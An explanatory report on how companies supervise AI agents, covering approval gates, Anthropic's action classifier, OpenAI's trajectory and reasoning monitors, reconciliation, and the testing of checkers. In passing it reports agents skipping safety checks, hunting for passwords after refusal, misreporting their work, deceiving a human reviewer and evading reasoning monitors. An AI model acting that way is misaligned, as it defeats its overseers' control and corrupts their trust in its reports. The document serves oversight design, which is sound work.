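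Interviews with programmers give another reason to think that rejecting a plan is often part of writing it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least once a week, and 12 used them every day. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work:

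- a priori control, which means setting permissions and standing instructions before giving the agent a task;
- co-planning, in which the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the task into small pieces;
- real-time monitoring of the agent as it works;
- post hoc review of what it produced.

The developers described co-planning as a negotiation, with several rounds of questions and corrections. They talked most about reviewing agents' work afterward and rarely monitored agents in real time. One developer had to stop an agent that had gone off course, rewrite the prompt and start again, because the agent did not recover when redirected.

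During post hoc review, several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and checked it because that was easier than checking the code. Doing this on a live system would be dangerous. Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks, although the plan a supervisor would have approved included all five. Plan approval therefore needs a checker that compares each action with the plan and requires a new approval when the agent departs from it.

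The sample limits how widely the findings of Dhanorkar and colleagues apply. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and the researchers suggest this is why the developers saw little need to watch the agents run. An agent that works on a payment service all night may need more watching. The researchers also acknowledge that their four categories partly reflect their questions, because they asked separately about the time before, during and after a run.

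Many Claude Code users have avoided approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic found that most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because Python programs can delete files or send data just as shell commands can. In addition, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

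These settings show that people who find a gate tiresome may remove it if they can. The users weren't necessarily careless, since someone who runs an agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it may sensibly allow everything. But each click on "don't ask again" moves a whole class of actions out of the third row of the sorting table, without anyone asking the questions that put it there. In a control room, the approval screen shouldn't offer that button. A supervisor who thinks a gate is useless can propose removing it, and someone else can decide the next day, using the record of past approvals.

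### How much should people approve?

The best argument for having a person approve every consequential action is that agents may not behave like human staff. The FSB's draft guidance suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. If so, a manager can learn little from years of experience with human staff about which of an agent's decisions to trust, and it is prudent to check before anything irreversible happens. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB applies this caution selectively, tying the intensity of oversight to how important and risky a use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

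It is hard to decide which actions count as "consequential". If 1% of the invented operation's actions do, supervisors have 10,000 approvals a day on top of the checker's alerts, and they will probably get worse at handling both. Approval is also expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the AI model itself.

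Because of those costs, supporters of supervision by exception would spend people's time on flagged actions, where a review is worth most according to the table of gate values. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* finds some support for this in the FSB's June draft, describing the draft's advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. But people then see only the actions the checker flags, so any kind of harm it cannot recognise goes through every time.

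The consultancy Thoughtworks would go further and remove people from individual tasks, which it calls "no-human operations". It began in late 2024 with AI that suggested answers to human operators. By the third quarter of 2025, agents were giving the first response to low-risk requests, and Thoughtworks worried that reviewers might be approving the output without checking it. In September 2026 it decided to move all its triage (sorting incoming requests) to small, cheap models that classify requests instead of writing text. Each request now goes through the same steps, and the system either fixes the problem or escalates it. People observe or help the system but no longer intervene in individual tasks.

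Thoughtworks argues that the risk has moved to what it calls the control plane, the layer of models, playbooks and approval gates that determines how the system handles every request. This is a strong argument for moving people's attention there, since a bad playbook harms every incident of its kind, while a bad fix harms one incident and whatever depends on it. It is a weaker argument for removing people from tasks altogether. Thoughtworks supports removing them with its own experience of building such systems commercially. It also names deciding when the system needs a person as the main risk of the final stage. Whatever it is called, a system that escalates to people still has them handling exceptions.

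For most of the million daily actions, supervision by exception is the only one of the three positions that uses what supervisors know and fits the time they have. But changes to the control plane are good candidates for a gate. They are few, affect many systems and can usually wait until morning, and the engineers who run the service have information about it that the checker lacks. A company could let agents restart servers without approval but require two engineers to approve any change to the rule for when restarts are allowed.

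### Substitutes for approval

A company can often avoid the choice between a slow gate and an unguarded action by changing the action.

**Narrow permissions** make some harms impossible. The gym's booking system did not enforce the rule about who could cancel a booking, and the agent found the gap. The system that carries out the action has to enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore a limit that is only in its instructions or on a screen. Permissions also tend to be wider than the task. At Anthropic, an agent whose task was to give someone read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Some permissions should not be available on request. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command personally.

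In a **dry run**, the agent runs a command in a mode that reports what it would change without changing anything. If the report shows that a clean-up command meant to remove three machines would remove 3,000, a simple rule can stop it without human help. Thoughtworks' agents do something similar when they test a proposed fix in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the working environment. These tests can mislead if the live system changes before the real run, or if the sandbox lacks something the live system has, such as customer traffic.

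**Holding periods** make an irreversible action reversible for a while. The company can hold a large refund for four hours before the money leaves, or keep deleted data in a recovery area for 30 days. The agent keeps working, and nobody has to wait by a screen. But the delay only helps if a person or a second automated check reviews the action before the time runs out. Holding periods also suit few emergencies, because an intruder could do more damage while the company waits to lock an account.

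A **two-person rule** divides one action between parties who must agree. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* applies this to payments, so that no single party can request, approve and execute the same transfer. It also recommends tying the approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent can't get approval for one payment and then send another.

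Two approvers catch less than people tend to expect. If each independently catches 13.6% of harmful actions, together they catch about 25%. But they are rarely independent, since both read the same description of the action and each may relax because the other is there. Two copies of one AI model are likely to share even more of their mistakes. The company must also verify the approvers' identities. SC Media describes a safety evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that an agent had written malicious code and then invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it.

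## Building the automated checker

Approval gates, permissions and holding periods cover the actions a company has singled out in advance. The checker handles the rest, which in the invented operation is nearly all of the million actions a day. It can be anything from a one-line rule to an AI model that reads everything an agent has written, and most companies will need more than one kind.

| Kind of checker | What it examines | When it acts | What it typically misses |
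|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and rate limits | The command, its target and how often it comes | Before the action | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Classifier of single actions | One proposed action and the request behind it | Before the action | Actions that look authorised but aren't |
| Trajectory monitor | The whole sequence of actions in a session | During the session or soon after it | A single action that does its damage at once |
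| Reasoning monitor | What the agent writes to itself as it works | During the session or soon after it | Intentions the agent doesn't write down |
| Reconciliation | Results, compared with records the agent can't alter | Minutes to a day later | Wrong actions that the agent reported accurately |

### Fixed rules and rate limits

A fixed rule compares an action with a written condition and always produces the same result. In Claude Code's auto mode, two sets of rules run before the classifier. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, and anything else the user has chosen to allow. The second lets the agent edit files inside its own project, where a person can review and undo the edits. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow rules that many users have written, so the commands they cover still reach the classifier, but Anthropic acknowledges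 that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

An operations team could write similar rules that block any refund above $5,000 and let agents read logs freely. These rules are fast and easy to audit, but one that checks only the amount would allow an $80 refund to the wrong customer.

A rate limit counts actions over time, so it responds to speed, which is only loosely related to harm. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) shows this with a test that sent about 250 samples a second through a security system that flags anyone making 60 or more requests a minute. The system correctly identified the traffic as abnormal, so it recorded many false positives on harmless samples.

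The right limit depends on how many agents share the work. The invented operation averages 694 actions a minute. If ten agents share them, each takes about 69, and a limit of 60 would flag all ten all day. If a hundred agents share them, each takes about seven, and one of them could issue wrong refunds at eight times its normal pace without reaching the limit. A separate limit for each kind of action, set from the company's own records, avoids both problems.

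### A classifier of single actions

Rules can't judge whether anyone wanted the action. Deleting a server is correct if an engineer asked for it and a disaster if the agent picked the wrong one. Anthropic's classifier is meant to make that judgement for the actions its rules don't settle, such as shell commands and calls to outside services. In March 2026 it was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from written instructions:

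1. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it back.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's comments or the results the tools returned.
3. The first stage answers yes or no to blocking, without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.
4. If it answers yes, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons before it decides.
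5. If the second stage also objects, the software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. Otherwise the action runs.

The instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, turning off logging and skipping review on shared systems. The classifier checks an action against those rules, then against a list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. It treats whatever the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A company can edit the rules and exceptions and list the systems it trusts.

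Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear those actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the harmful actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate.

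In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Operations staff could reduce the problem by making requests specific. For example, "restart server 12" is clearer than "fix the memory problem on the payment servers", which leaves open whether the agent may restart all of them at once.

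### The alerts it would produce

The share of alerts that are real depends on three numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, it is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With Anthropic's March figures in place of the invented error rates used so far, a day in the operation looks like this:

| | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions let through | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
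|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | 7 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |

The full pipeline gives supervisors 4,083 alerts a day, of which one in 49 is real. At 30 seconds each, those alerts would take 34 hours to review, compared with about 709 hours for the alerts from the first stage alone. The second stage is therefore worth having, even though it lets ten more harmful actions through. Both error rates come from programming work, and the 17% rate is based on only 52 cases, so a company should replace them with its own as soon as it can.

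Lowering the miss rate does almost nothing to reduce the supervisors' workload. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful actions, 2.4% of alerts would be real instead of 2%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%. The share of real alerts shrinks as the agents improve. If they took only ten harmful actions a day, the classifier would still raise about 4,000 false alarms, and about one alert in 480 would be real.

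Fixed rules can reduce false alarms. Suppose they let 600,000 of the daily actions skip the classifier because those actions only read data and cannot do harm. If the classifier's error rates stay the same on the other 400,000, false alarms fall to about 1,600 and nearly 5% of alerts are real.

A company can also choose the trade-off separately for each class of action. If one class consists of 10,000 actions a day that nobody could undo in time, the company could block any that are flagged, based on the first stage alone. That would raise false alarms in that class from 40 to about 850 a day, but reduce the share of harm missed from 17% to 6.6%.

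### After a block

When Claude Code blocks a command, it returns the refusal to the agent as the command's result, with an instruction not to work around the block, so a false alarm usually means just one retry. If the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session while nobody is attached to approve its actions, Claude Code ends the process.

The limit on consecutive blocks matters because each retry gives the checker another chance to miss a harmful action. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three harmful routes would get at least one through 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower.

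The limit of twenty blocks suits a programming session better than an agent that runs for weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 actions. An operations team would do better to count blocks per thousand actions, or to reset the count every shift.

The team must also decide which blocks to report to supervisors. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Sending every block to the control room produces the 4,083 alerts. Sending only repeated blocks produces far fewer, but nobody learns about an agent that tried once to wipe a database and went on to something else. A reasonable compromise is to alert supervisors immediately when the blocked action would have been irreversible, and to log the others for someone to read the next day.

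### Monitoring whole trajectories

A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions in one session. Suppose an agent takes all six payment servers out of service for maintenance, one by one. Each step is routine by itself, but the sixth stops all payments. Anthropic's classifier might catch this, since it receives the earlier tool calls, but it still evaluates one action at a time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company added a trajectory monitor. One of its internal models could work alone for very long periods and often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models gave up. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that watches the session as it develops for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor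 can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no numbers. The agent also may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every rerun. One of these misses was a command to kill every process the agent could reach on its machine, which did nothing because it timed out. Someone running a payment service would probably judge the command's severity by the damage it would have done if it had worked.

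When one agent delegates work to another, the trajectory becomes harder to follow because the second agent receives its instructions as though they came from a user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the original request is still available for comparison, and again on the second agent's full list of actions before the results go back to the first.

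### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use. Alicia Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article written with AI assistance, describes an early version of the monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the complete record of each session, including the conversation, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigned a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. It alerted the safety and security teams to anything suspicious but could not block an action.

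OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, or fewer than seven a day, and many of those came from staff testing the system. None reached the highest level. The low count partly reflects where OpenAI set the threshold. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as agents getting round restrictions or misreporting their work, each occurred in less than 1% of traffic. If one of these occurred in 0.1% of 20 million sessions, there would be 20,000 cases, nearly all below the level of a moderate alert.

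The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported on their own, and some they hadn't reported. This is only weak evidence that it misses little, because employees report what they notice, and those incidents are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times obviously and 80 times subtly, and employees report ten of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious cases and none of the subtle ones would flag every reported case while missing 80% of the misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the match with employee reports doesn't rule out subtler problems, and that it can't yet give a reliable miss rate for real traffic.

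A checker also misses everything that never reaches it. OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside this monitor, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Rein and Kaufman (2026) later examined coverage from inside the company in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They estimated that the system up to 21 July covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures may describe different traffic, since OpenAI's covered only coding agents. The monitors were not running on the internal security evaluations during which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. If the invented operation's checker received only 90% of actions, it would catch about 75 harmful ones a day instead of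 83.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as covering all internal use of tools by Astra models and paging people who can stop the work. The present system, set out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), has four layers, so that the expensive checks run on fewer cases:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it runs.
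- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to call a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the reviewer also receives a random 5% of what the probes pass. In the invented operation, that would be about 50,000 actions a day, containing on average fewer than one of the 17 misses. Reviewing them would stop very little harm, but over a few months it would show what kinds of harm the checker lets through, if the reviewer can recognise them.

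The probes don't check internal coding traffic. The reviewer examines it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a September case, the monitors took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is quick enough to stop a long intrusion. But the invented operation's agents take more than 20,000 actions in half an hour, about two of them harmful, so a monitor of this kind suits harm that someone can still undo, while harm that happens too fast for that needs a check before the action.

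### Whether the checker should read the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's monitor reads this text while Anthropic's classifier doesn't, and both companies have good reasons for their choice.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a problem that isn't visible in its actions. Shapiro describes agents whose private reasoning showed doubts or unverified steps while their reports presented the conclusions as settled. In the invented operation, an agent might write in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm which customer was owed a refund, then issue one and report success. The refund would look like any other to a checker given only the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring reasoning because it can detect an intent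 to misbehave. It recommends using other methods as well, because monitoring reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also withholds tool results, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic added both to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the real cases of overstepping. Also withholding the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

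Since the agent still reads the tool results, a separate probe scans them for planted instructions and warns the agent. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of how well the checker works, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models with permission checks turned off.

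Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. That supports Anthropic's worry, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. Exame notes that other researchers found situations in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

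The two designs do different jobs, and Anthropic calls them complementary. A sensible live system would use a classifier that can't read the agent's arguments to block actions, and a separate monitor to read the reasoning afterwards and raise alerts. The monitor should not be able to overrule the classifier's blocks. Before relying on the monitor, a company should test it on the same cases with and without the reasoning, since the British result suggests that extra information can make a monitor worse.

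### How readable the reasoning still is

A reasoning monitor depends on what the agent chooses to write, and the newest models write less that it can use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at deliberately shaping their reasoning text and described this as reassuring. By September this was less true. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Forkast puts the measure of control at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, though these figures are second-hand.

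Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety limits overall. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that monitorability also fell in the standard tests, where no one pushed the model to hide. In November, the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, although monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

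OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. It examines how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well the model can control what it writes. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

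Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. The stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. A company that buys its agents can't add this stage itself, and it can't assume that a reasoning monitor will work as well after the supplier's next update. It should treat the reasoning as a source of extra alerts and make sure its other checkers are adequate without it.

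### Reconciling results with independent records

Every checker described so far depends partly on what passes through the agent's session. Reconciliation compares the results with records kept by the systems that carried out the work. OpenAI's fourth layer does this with network logs, and accountants have long done it with bank statements. Reconciliation is especially useful for agents because they sometimes misreport their work. Shapiro lists cases in which agents misstated which tools they had used, what the tools had returned, or whether they had finished a task.

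Suppose the agents report 2,000 refunds in a day. A program matches each one to the payment processor's ledger by account, amount and time. If a reported refund is missing from the ledger, it never happened, and a customer is still waiting for money. A refund that appears only in the ledger is more serious, because an agent moved money without reporting it. The program doesn't have to interpret intentions, so it should raise few false alarms once it allows for ordinary posting delays.

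The agents must not be able to write to the ledger or choose which entries the program receives. The comparison also has to include a record of what should have happened. If an agent refunds the same order twice and reports both refunds accurately, the report and the ledger will match, and only the order will show that the company owed just one refund.

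## Checking the automated checker

The program that compares refunds with the payment ledger can fail too. If somebody changes the format of the ledger's export file, the program may read no entries and therefore report no discrepancies. The company could add a second program to watch the first, but the second could fail in the same way, and so could an AI model that reviews the classifier's decisions. Philosophers call this a regress, because each added checker needs a checker of its own.

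The chain of checkers has to end in something that doesn't depend on another checker of the same kind. The five candidates all have weaknesses that the company can test for.

| Where the chain can end | Why it needs no further checker | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | The testers know the right answer in advance | The cases don't resemble real harm | Compare the kinds of case with the kinds of harm in past incidents |
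| Independent outcome records | A ledger or a customer shows what happened, whatever the checker concluded | The records arrive late, and some harm leaves none | Count how many past incidents the records would have revealed |
| Simple hard limits | Engineers can test nearly everything the limit does | Somebody removes or raises the limit | Try to exceed it on purpose |
| Outside audit | The auditors didn't build the checker | The company chooses what they look at | Let them choose the cases and keep some secret |
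| A named owner | One person has to act on a failed test | The owner lacks the time or authority to act | Send a failed result unannounced and time the response |

Hard limits are the easiest checks to trust. If the payment system refuses refunds above $5,000, engineers can try $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001 and be fairly sure how it treats every other amount. They can't test a language model that way, because it might have to judge endless different situations. A limit also contains the damage when the checker fails. If the payment system stops all refunds once they reach $100,000 in a day, a broken checker can't cost the company more than that per day in refunds.

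Limits also need testing, because simple rules can disappear. NERC's *Loss of EMS IT Communications Disabled* (2013) describes such a case in the control system of a power grid. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.) When engineers took a login server out of service for maintenance, the system failed to switch to a remote one because somebody had accidentally deleted the firewall rule that allowed the switch.

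### Precedents in aviation and industry

Aviation engineers faced the problem of how to check the checker when they began to use software to check other software. Under DO-330, the standard for such tools that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011, a tool needs no special proof if people verify its output. If they rely on the tool in place of a required step, they must qualify it by showing that it does what they need in the setting where they use it.

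DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification. It requires more evidence for a tool that could put an error into flight software than for one that could only fail to notice an error. For the most critical software, a checking tool also needs more evidence if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks.

At Anthropic's error rates, the checker in the hypothetical operation flags about 4,083 actions a day and passes the other 995,917. Supervisors review only the flagged actions, so by aviation's logic most of the testing should go into the actions the checker passes. A company that replaces its approval gates with a checker should also demand more evidence that the checker works than a company that adds a checker and keeps its gates.

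IEC 61508, an international standard, covers electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant. These systems may do nothing for months, so a fault can remain hidden until someone needs the system. The standard therefore calls for proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults. If hidden faults arise at an average rate λ and engineers test at intervals of *T*, each fault lasts about *T*/2 before a test finds it, and the system is out of action for roughly λ*T*/2 of the time.

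Suppose a software change disconnects the invented operation's checker about once a year without anyone noticing. If the company tests the connection every 90 days, the fault lasts 45 days on average, and the checker misses about 3,700 harmful actions it would otherwise have caught. With hourly tests, it misses about two.

IEC 61508 also sets out how independent an assessor must be. An independent person may be enough for the least critical systems, while the most critical need a separate organisation. By the same reasoning, a colleague from another team could test a checker for support tickets, and an outside firm could test one for payments.

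These standards only partly fit a checker built on a language model. They assume that engineers can write down what the tool should do, which is hard when it must judge whether a user would have wanted an action. A language model may also give different answers to the same input. Testing such a checker therefore mostly means estimating how often it is wrong.

### What a set of test cases can show

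Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real cases comes from nine misses in 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In the hypothetical operation, 9 to 30 harmful actions could get through each day.

The miss rate for the 1,000 synthetic data leaks was 5.7%, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. A company that had tested only synthetic leaks would have expected about six misses a day instead of 17, and testing more of them wouldn't have corrected that estimate.

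The real cases leave out any harm that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs. Repeating a test makes sense when a model's answers vary, but it does not add to the 52 situations tested.

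A company can get a narrower interval by seeding more cases. If the checker catches a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the automated checker catches 255 of 300 test cases, its detection rate is 85%, plus or minus 4 points. Halving that margin would take about 1,200 cases. Frequent tests make human supervisors more alert than usual, but a classifier's judgement of one session doesn't depend on how many others it has seen. A company can therefore run hundreds of cases through a copy of the classifier in one night.

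The 85% applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the 300 cases consist of 50 each of six kinds of harm. The checker could catch all 250 cases of the first five kinds and only 5 of the 50 wrong network changes, and still score 85%. If network changes caused 60% of the harm in practice, the checker would catch only 46% of it overall. The company should therefore report a detection rate for each kind of harm, although 50 cases leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when the rate is near 85%.

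Good test cases come from incidents and near misses. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Another agent was refused access to a system and began searching configuration files for other passwords. An operations team could recreate both cases with its own tools.

The team should also seed cases in which the user approved something similar to the agent's action but not the action itself, since misread consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Without these cases, the test will overstate how well the checker performs.

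### Why random audits find so little

Seeded cases are artificial, so a company may prefer to have people review a random sample of the actions that the checker passed. The rule of three gives the sample size needed. If *n* reviews find no harm, the true rate of harm among passed actions is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, when a share *p* of those actions is harmful, the chance that *n* reviews all find no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

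In the invented operation, the checker misses about 17 harmful actions among the million taken each day. Confirming that the rate is no higher would require reviewing about 176,000 actions without finding a harmful one, which would take about 1,470 hours at 30 seconds each. The audit would usually fail even if the rate really were 17 per million, because a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful action. All this assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

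In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, even when a system combines several separately written programs. Aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or over 340,000 years. By the same rule, a vendor who says a checker misses one harmful action in a million would need to test it on three million harmful actions, and the checker would have to catch them all.

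Audits become practical when they concentrate on riskier actions. Suppose 10,000 of the passed actions each day are of types that can't be undone in time, and half of the 17 misses are among them. Then about 3,500 reviews that found no misses, or 29 hours of work, would show that the miss rate for those types is no worse than expected. A small random sample of everything else can still find kinds of harm that nobody thought to seed, but it can't measure how common they are.

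### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second checker reduces misses only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. Two checkers that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3% if their mistakes were independent, but still 17% if they missed the same actions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In one case, a single vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated aircraft system, and the aircraft crashed.

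*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification but were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on a million random cases.

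Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their result came from one small program. It means that redundant systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that redundancy is useless. Some supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms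 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometric error, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

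Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. But one bad program caused more than half of all failures, so the gain probably came largely from outvoting it. Voting couldn't correct the shared error, and the worst group of three still failed on 419 cases, about as many as a typical faulty program.

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

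Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In the 71-model set, sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models by about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more even when from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

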